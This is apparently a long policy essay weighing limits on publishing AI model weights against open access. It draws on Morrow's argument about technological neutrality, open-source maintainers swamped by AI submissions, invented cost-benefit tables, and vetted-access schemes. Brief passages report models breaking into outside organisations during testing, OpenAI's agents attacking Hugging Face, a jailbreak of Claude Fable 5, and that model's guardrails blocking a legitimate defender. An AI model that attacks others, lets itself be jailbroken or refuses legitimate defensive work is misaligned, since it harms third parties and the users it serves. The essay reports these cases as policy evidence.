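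If all hundred boats buy it, each gains $5,000 and loses 80 × $100 = $8,000, so each is $3,000 worse off than before the invention. But a captain who gives it up alone loses $5,000 and saves only $100. With these numbers, the fleet as a whole is better off than before the invention until 40 boats have the gear, and worse off after that. The gear hasn't changed and the captains are no greedier, so the harm comes from the number of boats that have it.

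His other cases depend on impatience, the tendency of most people to give too much weight to immediate rewards. Television is pleasant right away, while learning an instrument is frustrating at first and takes a few years to become rewarding, so cheap entertainment can draw people away from things they would have been happier to have done. The two problems can reinforce each other. As more people stay at home, community groups get worse, which gives others another reason to stay home.

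### Are these preferences vicious?

A believer in neutrality can reply that vicious preferences are to blame after all, because the captains are selfish and the television viewers are weak. Morrow denies that we may condemn people for such preferences. Someone who would sacrifice nothing for the public good deserves condemnation, but morality doesn't plausibly require a captain to give up $5,000 a year when doing so won't save the fish. The viewers' impatience is more a psychological foible than a moral failing.

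He also argues that it wouldn't help much if these preferences were condemnable, because nearly everyone has them and nobody can eradicate them. We don't excuse a toxic insecticide by saying that the real problem is the human body's susceptibility to poison. If the thesis holds only for people without such preferences, we can't use it to predict what a technology will do in the actual world. Here he stops trying to refute the strict thesis and argues that it doesn't matter, which may be more useful to anyone deciding about a release.

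In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher sympathises with Morrow but questions some of Morrow's distinctions. For example, he thinks neutrality is too easy to establish if the neutrality thesis's ignorance clause covers any harm that results from ignorance. Danaher would count only blameworthy ignorance, which would make the thesis easier to refute.

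Danaher's other doubt helps the defenders of neutrality. A captain who understands how overfishing works, and knows that he is contributing to it, seems to deserve some censure, and Danaher says the same of himself when he spends a whole afternoon streaming a series. If he is right, Morrow's cases get weaker as people learn about the harm. But Morrow's definition of vice requires condemning a person merely for having a preference, which goes well beyond some censure for an act. His captains can therefore be a little blameworthy and still minimally decent.

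### Maintainers and machine-written submissions

Open-source software provides a recent AI case in which most users seem decent. Outsiders propose changes to a project through pull requests, and the project's maintainers, often volunteers, review them. With AI tools, a plausible change takes much less effort to write, but a skilled person still has to check it. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, describe this as a tragedy of the commons, with reviewers' time as the shared resource. The contributor gets a quick fix and a longer public record of contributions, while the reviewers bear the burden. One team in the online discussions they studied reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers.

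Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, looked for the effect in 294 widely used projects. They used activity from 2023 and 2024 to project activity in 2025. The projects received 6.8 percent more pull requests that year than projected, or about 27,000 extra. The projects' acceptance rate for pull requests from one-time contributors was 18 percent below the projection.

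The average effect was smaller than the word "flood" suggests. Across all contributors, the acceptance rate fell only about 1 percent below the projection, and there were fewer new issues, such as bug reports, than projected. Afroz and colleagues also had no comparison group, so other changes in 2025 may have contributed to these differences. Some projects were affected much more than others. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, people who ran projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of incoming changes were low-quality or AI-generated, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026).

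The contributors' motives are mixed. Some submitted fabricated screenshots, which is hard to excuse, but many apparently wanted to improve their CVs in a bad job market. Six in ten developers in the survey said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. These people are minimally decent by Morrow's standard, and probably by anyone's.

Security reports show this more clearly, because a report can be accurate and well meant and still be a burden. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained in May 2026 that its security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same bugs with the same tools. The first report of a bug helps the project, but the fiftieth only adds work. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), Torvalds has now told people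 who find bugs this way that somebody else has probably found them too. That weakens the defense that the model is neutral and the problem is only that people don't know about each other's reports.

The experience of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, also suggests that ignorance is only part of the problem. The project ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because unfounded AI-written reports were taking up too much time. The unfounded reports had stopped by April. In October, according to Baltes and colleagues, the project was still receiving a high volume of accurate reports, many of them repetitive and hundreds of lines long.

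This case doesn't quite refute Morrow's strict thesis, which concerns bad consequences *on balance*, because accurate reports let maintainers fix real flaws, and that may well be worth the extra work. But it does show that decent people can each use a model reasonably and still exhaust maintainers with their combined use.

Published weights don't seem to be necessary for the problem to arise. The practitioners whom Afroz and colleagues quote mention Cursor, Claude and Gemini, which people generally use as services. The projects could also respond without restricting anyone's access to a model. Curl changed its incentives, and in June 2026 GitHub gave projects a way to limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open. Baltes and colleagues base their proposals on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that protected shared resources with rules they set themselves.

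### When the users are not decent

Someone who uses an AI model for fraud or sabotage has a vicious preference, so deliberate misuse, however common, doesn't refute the strict thesis. Morrow suggests extending his model to people as they are, many of whom have vicious preferences. Given those preferences, we can sometimes predict that an invention will make the world worse.

Another of his extensions covers people with a limited conscience, which we can represent as a penalty they feel for acting wrongly. Someone who would never spend a week writing fake reviews of a rival's restaurant might do it if it took a minute, because the penalty is the same but the task takes almost no effort.

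An invented example shows how this works for a release. Suppose that criminals attempt five attacks of some kind each year, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. A developer then opens a model that makes attacks much cheaper, and the number of attempts rises to 60. The success rate stays the same, so the expected number of successes rises from 0.5 to 6, an increase of 5.5. Meanwhile, a million ordinary users each gain $200 a year from the model, or $200 million altogether. The net effect is

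ordinary users × gain per user − added attempts × success rate × harm per success.

Whether this is positive depends on how much harm each success does.

| Harm per success | Added harm | Users' gain | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $275 million | $200 million | Loss of $75 million |
| $20 million | $110 million | $200 million | Gain of $90 million |

The release breaks even at about $36 million of harm per successful attack, but the other estimates matter just as much. If the new attackers are less skilled and succeed only one time in twenty, the added harm at $50 million per success falls to $137.5 million, and the release is a net gain. Hosting the model and blocking half of the new attempts would have the same effect, provided that ordinary users lost nothing, but a developer that had published the weights could not block those attempts.

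At $50 million per success, attacks cost $25 million a year before the release and $300 million afterwards. The attackers' preferences didn't change, so they don't explain the increase, which depends on the developer's decision. The example shows that a release can do net harm even if almost all users are decent and the rest are fully to blame for what they do.

It can't show that any real release does net harm, because its numbers are invented and a plausible change to one of them reverses the result. It also treats a dollar gained by a user as equal to a dollar lost by a victim, which is questionable when a few people bear very large losses, and more so when some of them die. Even a clear net loss wouldn't settle whether anyone should restrict the release, since Morrow himself warns that social control needs further argument.

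Breadth of access has a different effect here than in the fishery. If half as many people could use the model, and attackers were just as common among them, the gain and the added harm would both halve. A net loss would shrink, but it would become a gain only if the developer kept out attackers in particular. In the fishery, the tenth boat does no damage and the ninetieth does a lot, so limiting numbers would help even if every captain were equally decent.

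Morrow's main examples are all technologies that push people towards bad results. Danaher points out that technologies can also push people towards good ones. Cheaper monitoring makes it easier to enforce a fishing quota, and cheaper medicines are easier to distribute widely. AI has caused trouble for maintainers, but it has also given them some relief. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI tools to help vet submissions, usually to summarise a change or look for logic errors.

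## The case for limiting release

Morrow rejects the neutrality thesis but still thinks that mostly unrestricted research might be best, because effects are hard to predict and penalties could deter inventors. A forecaster would need to know what people want now, how the invention will change their behaviour, and how that behaviour will interact, perhaps decades later, with technologies nobody has thought of yet.

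These are better reasons against limits on research than against limits on release. By the time a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, it has already built the model and can test whether it can break into a hospital's computers. That test doesn't require predicting the next fifty years. A limit on release also doesn't punish anyone for failing to predict the future, though it could still discourage investment if companies expect to build models they can't sell.

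Morrow also suspects that we can more often predict which design for an invention will have the best effects than whether the invention will be good overall. He imagines an online service that provides information about politicians' records. If it is hard to use, only well-funded interest groups will use it, but if it is easy, some ordinary voters will too. Hosting a model and publishing its weights are two designs in roughly this sense, so someone might be able to rank them without knowing whether AI will be good for the world.

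Morrow admits that his two reasons may not be decisive. But people who want to limit release still need a reason beyond the claim that the models aren't neutral.

### What the argument needs

Something like these five premises would close the gap:

1. Wide access to the model adds serious harm to what people could already do.
2. Much of the harm falls on people who did not choose the risk.
3. Nobody can recall the model, and its safeguards do not last.
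4. Limiting release does more good than defending against misuse or punishing it, even after counting what legitimate users lose.
5. There is enough evidence to act on.

The premise about recall and safeguards applies only to open weights. The other four premises apply to any wide access, so there can be a case for limiting a hosted model too. That case is weaker because the developer can still withdraw a hosted model or change its safeguards after release.

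Some of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026 are not evidence that public release adds harm. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations. These happened while the companies were testing their own models, so keeping the models from the public would not have prevented them. The case for limiting release has to be based on what the public would do with a model.

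The premise about choice matters because we usually let people take risks with their own lives. Someone who spends every evening chatting to a bot may regret it, but that is a poor reason to keep the bot from everyone else. When criminals use a model to attack a hospital, however, the patients did not agree to the risk. Open-source maintainers are somewhere in between, since they chose to run a project but not to read fifty reports of the same bug.

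Hosted models can also lose their safeguards for a while. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and people apparently jailbroke it (got round its refusals) soon afterwards (Stratechery, *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*). The US government pulled the model the same month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*). It isn't clear how closely the two events were connected, but nobody could have pulled Fable 5 if Anthropic had published the weights.

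Punishment and defence are the usual alternatives to restriction. Punishment comes after the harm, and only if the police can find the person responsible. Defence can work very well, but it takes time because security teams have to find the flaws in their software, fix them, and persuade everyone to install the fixes. A temporary limit on release can give them that time, so defenders may want one too.

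A developer that withholds a model can still release it later, but it can't take back a model it has already released. Someone might therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence for delaying a release than for banning it permanently.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer is careful, a problem arises when many of them can each make the same irreversible decision. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call it the unilateralist's curse.

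Suppose ten developers have models of about equal ability, and publishing even one of these models would do more harm than good. Each developer assesses its own model and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. If their judgments are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The chance that at least one developer publishes is therefore about 65 percent.

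| Developers | Each wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 5% of the time | Each wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 18% |

Twenty developers who are each right 95 percent of the time are about as likely to produce a mistaken release as ten who are each right 90 percent of the time. This can happen even if none of them is reckless or greedy. The result depends on the most optimistic developer, and each additional developer raises the chance that someone will be too optimistic.

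One remedy is for each developer to treat the others' restraint as evidence against release. If nine competent teams could have published something similar and didn't, the tenth should ask whether they saw a risk it missed. A stronger remedy is to require at least six of the ten developers to agree before any of them publishes, which would cut the chance of a mistaken release to about one in 7,000.

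These figures depend heavily on the developers' mistakes being independent. Developers use many of the same tests and read each other's results, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a mistaken release would be 10 percent regardless of how many developers there were, and a vote wouldn't lower it. The real figure is presumably between 10 and 65 percent.

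The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. Suppose publishing would be good, but any of ten parties can veto it, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. Then there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them blocks the release. So the argument supports joint decisions more than caution, and giving every worried party a veto would have the same flaw.

Özcan and colleagues describe developers reaching different conclusions about similar models. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks. Those benchmarks differ from Anthropic's tests, most of which it had not disclosed, so R1 may have been much less dangerous in the ways that worried Anthropic. But no common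 standard required anyone to check this before DeepSeek released R1.

DeepSeek's lighter checks for models weaker than the best open one might make the problem worse. After one developer's mistaken release, DeepSeek can more easily publish models up to the same level. The lighter checks still seem sensible for any single model, because one more weak model adds little.

### Who wants limits, and how strict

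Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued for limits on release when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. They agreed that openness had done substantial net good for most software and AI, and thought that existing models had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. But they expected some near-future models to be too risky to open, "at least initially". These models might become safe to open later, as society became more resilient and safety methods improved.

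A large part of the argument for limiting release is that AI models differ from ordinary open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in a program, other people can usually repair it and share the repair. Flaws in a model take a lot of time and money to study, and often have no simple fix. The developer also can't make people install an improved version, and anyone using the flaw to do harm has good reason to keep the old one.

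They recommended that risk assessments consider how people might alter a model, as well as how it behaves when released. OpenAI did this kind of assessment before publishing gpt-oss, by fine-tuning a version of the model for harm. They also wanted governments to use licences, liability law or fines to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

Anthropic is now the most prominent developer on this side of the debate, but it doesn't want to ban open weights. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering action against Chinese open-weight models, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining, but Anthropic still hadn't signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

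Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained why in a post published by Anthropic on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that a ban on open weights wouldn't help with this, since such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. His secondary fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones here, because they are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using them wouldn't reduce this risk, because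 the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He asked for three things instead:

- Tighter controls on the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- Action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's.
- Mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Only the testing would directly limit release. Amodei wrote that tests should establish whether open models pose more risk, and that nobody should decide this in advance. He also thinks testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. By contrast, Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that his colleague Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Amodei's position is easier to defend,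 because publishing a model that can't help with anything dangerous adds no danger, however many people download it.

By November, Amodei had become more insistent. In a new essay, he called for a law that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) bases his case on the idea that the size of the risk isn't fixed. He argues that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on which safeguards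 its developer chose and how well the developer tested them.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI as warning policymakers about powerful open weights. Days later, OpenAI signed the letter defending them. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI objects only to opening the most capable models, which would also fit its decision to publish gpt-oss.

Critics think Anthropic's distinction between a ban and a test is too convenient. The headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) goes on to accuse the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. This is unfair to the July post, which praises them for widening access and giving customers control, but the worry behind it is real. If the test requires safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and no open model has any, then mandatory testing would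 amount to a ban on the most capable open models. Amodei could answer that a model might also pass by lacking the dangerous capability, and that better safeguards for open weights may be possible. Until those safeguards exist, his policy would be much harder on capable open models than on equally capable closed ones.

Anthropic would also gain from strict rules for open models, since it sells access to closed ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accuses it of regulatory capture, by which he means using fear to win rules that its rivals can't meet. Amodei concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but says that this was never his goal. His motives don't affect whether the argument about recall is sound. The conflict of interest is a better reason to want somebody other than Anthropic to run the tests than to reject that argument.

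### Staged and vetted access

Developers have already limited several releases in 2026, mostly because of what the models can do in cybersecurity. They combine staged release with vetted access, which restricts a model or some of its capabilities to users the developer has checked.

| Model | Who got the full cyber capabilities | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos | Industry partners, then other vetted organisations | Claude Fable 5, with cyber safeguards, after a four-month delay |
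| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | A small group of approved users | A version that refuses advanced cyber requests |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Selected security partners | The weights, after two weeks |

Anthropic first gave Mythos to a group of companies under the name Project Glasswing. *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a 'Safe' Version* (2026) says this was meant to let the members prepare their systems before attackers had anything similar. In early June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. About a week later, it released Fable 5. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the company had planned wide access for February and spent the extra four months strengthening its protections. The apparent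 jailbreak soon afterwards suggests that four months was not enough.

The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Mythos 5 is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and that only vetted organisations can use it. This gives defenders access without giving it to everyone. Finding a flaw in order to fix it takes largely the same skills as finding one to exploit, so a model that refuses everybody is no use to defenders. OpenAI gave the same rationale for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, saying it wanted to impede attackers while making the capabilities as easy as possible for defenders to obtain.

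Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, the Chinese company Z.ai shared the model with security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding and confirming security flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 percent against 78.0. Nobody had independently verified these results when Baptista and Chen reported them. If they are roughly right, Z.ai openly released a model about as good at finding flaws as one to which Anthropic restricts access.

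An invented example shows what a short delay can achieve. Suppose that publishing a model has a 10 percent chance of causing harm worth 1,000 and a 90 percent chance of bringing benefits worth 50. The expected value of publishing now is

0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55.

Suppose instead that the developer first gives the model to trusted testers. The delay reduces the benefits to 45, but the testers recognise 80 percent of dangerous models, which the developer then keeps back. If they never raise a false alarm, the expected value becomes

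0.9 × 45 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20.5.

The delay changes the value of release from negative to positive. But if the testers recognise only 20 percent of dangerous models, the value falls to −39.5, and the developer would do better never to publish. With these numbers, the testers need to catch about 60 percent to break even. So two weeks with security partners, who unlike attackers have a deadline, might be very valuable or almost worthless, depending on how much they can find in that time.

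The benefit of withholding a model also depends on how soon someone else publishes a similar one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged one of the two, GLM-5.2, to have cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws.

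A limit that only the leading companies observe may therefore give defenders about half a year. That is long enough to fix a lot of software, but not to replace old systems that nobody maintains. It may be far too short for biological attacks, because Amodei expects defending against a new virus to take years.

### Tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose to match the degree of openness to how much safety a developer can demonstrate. Most models would remain open, including many of today's, and nobody would have to withdraw a model simply because it came out before the rules. A frontier model that exceeds the safety thresholds but is valuable for science would get a narrower release, in one of two ways:

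- **Verified downloads.** Only researchers with recognised credentials could obtain the weights. The model here is UK Biobank, which gives approved users access to medical data under security conditions.
- **Sandboxes.** Researchers could work with the model in a controlled environment without ever holding the weights.

Sandboxes are safer than verified downloads, because a verified researcher who downloads a model can still copy the file or have it stolen. The leak of Meta's first LLaMA is a bad precedent for verified downloads. Security conditions like UK Biobank's would make a leak less likely, but a leaked model might do more harm than leaked Biobank data, since it could help attackers anywhere.

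Someone also has to set the scheme's thresholds, and Özcan and colleagues would give much of this work to government AI safety institutes. One method is the safety case, in which a developer makes a precise claim about a model's safety, presents evidence, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. Özcan and colleagues want biologists, chemists and security specialists to help, because a general test of ability is a poor measure of whether a model would be useful to someone making a particular weapon.

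Advocates of limiting release accept that some future models may not be safe to open at any tier of access, which would leave most of the world without them. Developers who care about openness could still help people use the open models that already exist. This would be useful, though not enough for a researcher who needs the strongest model.

### Who decides who is trusted?

The most serious objection to vetted access is that a company that decides who is trustworthy controls who gets the most capable tools. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026), citing a remark he heard second-hand, accuses Anthropic of a vision in which only it and the US government decide who can use super powerful AI. The remark is poor evidence of what Anthropic wants, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because even a company with excellent intentions would have more power than most people would like to give it.

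Gatekeepers also make mistakes. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones, according to Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j, quoted in Cybernews. The victim of an attack in progress has about as legitimate a need for access as anyone. A vetting scheme could include an emergency procedure for such cases, but Hugging Face didn't need anyone's approval to use open models.

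Putting the government in charge would only partly solve the problem. The Journal reported that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that gives the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before their release. Officials are more accountable to voters than companies are, but they may favour their friends or block a model for political reasons. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) supports measures against the spread of dangerous AI but warns that over-regulation could centralise power and let some actors' values dominate.

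Supporters of limits can reply that publishing weights is also a private decision that affects other people's lives. When a company publishes a dangerous model, it effectively decides that every stranger is trustworthy enough to have it, and the people who bear the risk have no say. The choice to release is therefore no more democratic than the choice to withhold, although an open release does have the advantage of spreading power more widely afterwards.

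An independent body could oversee how a company chooses its trusted users. It could publish the criteria, require the company to explain refusals, and hear appeals. It could also make sure small companies and researchers in poorer countries have a realistic way to qualify. Seger and colleagues suggested democratic oversight of decisions about AI development and governance, though they admitted that every alternative to open release has shortcomings.

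Outside supervision would also make a company's restraint more dependable. Early in 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, which hadn't happened. Holden Karnofsky, who helped create the policy, said the old commitments had created pressure for internal risk assessments to understate what models could do. If a bad test result forces a company to stop work, the staff who run the test have a reason to hope for a good one.

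Amodei's proposed law addresses this conflict by having government agencies or licensed third parties run the tests. They would judge the model and its safeguards, but not necessarily whether the developer grants access fairly, so a vetting scheme would need separate supervision. That supervision matters more the longer a limit lasts, because permanent control over the strongest models would give a company far more power over others than the little Z.ai gets from giving security firms a two-week head start.

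## The case for open access

A company that controls access to the strongest models has power over everyone who needs them, and advocates of open access want to prevent that power from building up. They also object to comparing an open release with a world in which nobody has the model, because somebody already has it by the time its release is being considered.

### Withholding a model is not neutral either

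If wide access makes a model non-neutral by making some acts easier, limited access does too, because it makes those acts easier for the developer and its approved customers but not for everyone else. A developer that has trained a model and begun using it can't return to the situation before the model existed, so it has to choose who gets the new abilities.

This choice matters most when people compete. Suppose two small firms bid for the same contracts and each wins half. Then one firm gets a model that writes better bids, and it starts winning 70 percent. The other firm is as good at its job as before but has lost two-fifths of its business. Giving both firms the model would presumably bring them back to about half each.

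EleutherAI made an early version of this argument in 2022, when most developers of large language models kept them private and cited the risk of harm. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the people who argued against release wanted to keep such models from others but didn't argue that they should stop using them themselves. Black and colleagues didn't think this position should be taken seriously. They thought companies and governments rich enough to train a large model were far more likely to do large-scale harm with it than a random individual.

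Supporters of open access are right about what their opponents wanted, but they dismiss it too quickly. Pharmacists keep morphine and refuse to sell it to most people who ask. We don't call this hypocrisy, because pharmacists need a licence and answer to inspectors. An AI company that keeps a model to itself for safety reasons should also have to answer to someone.

The random individual is also the wrong comparison, because publishing weights makes them available to everyone, and the worst of several million people matters more than the average one. Companies and governments keep their models after a public release, so release reduces the harm they do only if it helps others compete with or resist them.

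The argument that closure isn't neutral is stronger against vetted access than against an ordinary hosted service. Anyone with an internet connection and a little money can use most commercial chatbots, though they can't inspect the model, alter it freely or keep it. Neither the non-neutrality of a model nor that of closure proves whether the developer should publish the model. But because closure isn't neutral, withholding the model needs a justification too.

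### Control by a few firms or states

If AI models become a basic technology, whoever controls them can set the terms on which other people do business, study or speak. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, warned against having "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world" (quoted in Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023). On 22 July 2026, more than 200 American startups warned the Trump administration that restricting foreign models could create a monopoly among the AI giants, according to *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* in The Indian Express.

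Open weights limit this kind of control because any company with enough hardware can offer the model. A closed developer that raises its prices or turns customers away will lose some of them to these companies. There is evidence that many customers are willing to switch. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In August 2026, 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter (a token is a word or part of a word) went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure excludes models that companies run on their own machines, but it also excludes everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more readily than most customers do.

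Most of the competition therefore comes from a handful of companies in one country, and they may not keep releasing their models' weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. China's commerce ministry has also drafted rules that could restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

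If the supply of new open models stopped, people could keep using the weights they had, which is an advantage over a hosted Chinese model that Beijing could order switched off. But if the best open model were four months behind the closed frontier when publication stopped, it would be sixteen months behind a year later, assuming the frontier kept moving at the same pace. The old weights would still be enough for someone who needs a decent translator, but not for someone who has to keep up with a rival.

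### Independence from the provider

The customers of a closed model depend on its provider and on anyone who can give the provider orders. When the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in the summer of 2026, the models were offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic disputed how serious the underlying security flaw was. A company that had built its product on Fable lost access to the model even though it had no part in that dispute.

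A provider's safety rules can also block legitimate users. Hugging Face's head of machine learning told CNBC that the company tried Fable 5 before turning to open models during the July attack, but the model's guardrails couldn't distinguish the defender from the attacker. CNBC's report appears in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Hugging Face then contained the attack quickly with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, lists authorised security testing, regulated work and the analysis of sensitive data among the professional work that needs open models.

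Some dependence on AI companies is harder to notice. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* how these companies sell coding assistants. A monthly subscription is several times cheaper than paying for the same model through an API, but the customer has to use the company's own tool. The tool collects the programmer's instructions, corrections and reasons for rejecting a draft, which are valuable for training the next model. Programmers who run an open model on their own machines keep this information to themselves.

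Few users become fully independent, though. Someone who rents an open model from a host depends on that host, even if another is easy to find. Users are also subject to their own government's rules. The Trump administration has considered making American companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Under such a rule, Airbnb would have to state on its website that its customer-service agent runs on Qwen.

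### Outside research and audit

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal workings as well as its outputs. EleutherAI also published partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX, saved every 1,000 steps of a 150,000-step training run, so that others could study how its abilities developed. Black and colleagues noted that earlier open models had already enabled research on the limits and ethics of language models, including how much of their training text they memorise.

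Auditing through an API is more precarious because the company can monitor what auditors do and revoke their access. According to Tan and colleagues, researchers often can't verify which version they are testing, or whether it behaves the same way for ordinary customers. With published weights, anyone who doubts a result can rerun the test on the same file.

But a model's weights don't include its training data or methods. Tan and colleagues argue that without these, outsiders can't verify a developer's safety claims or fully understand why a model behaves as it does. Auditing an open model such as Kimi K3 also provides only limited evidence about a closed one such as Claude. Some findings probably carry over, since developers build their models in similar ways, but nobody can know which without testing the closed model too.

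Seger and colleagues think that offering hosted or gated access to a model, instead of publishing it, can keep some of the benefits of outside study while reducing misuse. A law that gave independent auditors deep access to the strongest closed models would probably achieve more than publishing a weaker model. Still, nobody needs permission to study open weights, which matters to a researcher whose findings might embarrass the company.

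### Local languages and needs

Mostaque defended the release of Stable Diffusion by saying that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam except the Vietnamese. A language with few speakers is a small market, so a large AI company has little commercial reason to serve it well. If the weights are public, a local university can itself try to improve the model.

Efforts to extend open models to more languages have had mixed results. BLOOM, which worked in 46 languages, is the best-known success. Public computing grants in Europe also paid for models aimed at particular languages, such as GPT-SW3 for Swedish and Poro for Finnish. Tan and colleagues report that these projects achieved the intended language skills but split public resources so thinly that none could build a frontier model. European developers increasingly work on broadly multilingual models instead. Fine-tuning an existing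 open model costs much less than training a new one, but it works less well if the original training data contained little of the target language.

Businesses adapt models too. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility". Adaptation can also change how a model handles political topics. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) recounts that users found DeepSeek's model wouldn't talk about Tiananmen Square. People who have the weights can try to train the model to discuss it, just as others train away the refusals that protect the public.

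### Lower cost

According to the congressional report, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. That is the extreme case, and businesses pay for finished work. If a failed attempt has to be repeated, the expected cost of a success is

(cost of tokens + cost of checking) ÷ success rate.

Suppose the open model's tokens cost a thirtieth as much, but it uses three times as many of them and succeeds half as often.

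| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, per attempt | $0.30 | $0.03 |
| Success rate | 90% | 45% |
| Cost per success if checking is free | $0.33 | $0.07 |
| Cost per success if checking an attempt costs $0.50 | $0.89 | $1.18 |

With these made-up numbers, the open model is about five times cheaper for work that a computer can check automatically, like code that has to pass a test, but more expensive if a person has to read every answer. The saving is real for some companies, since Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere all told the investigators that Chinese open-weight models were competitive on cost and performance. The congressional report doesn't evaluate the cost of running the models on one's own hardware, which gives the most independence.

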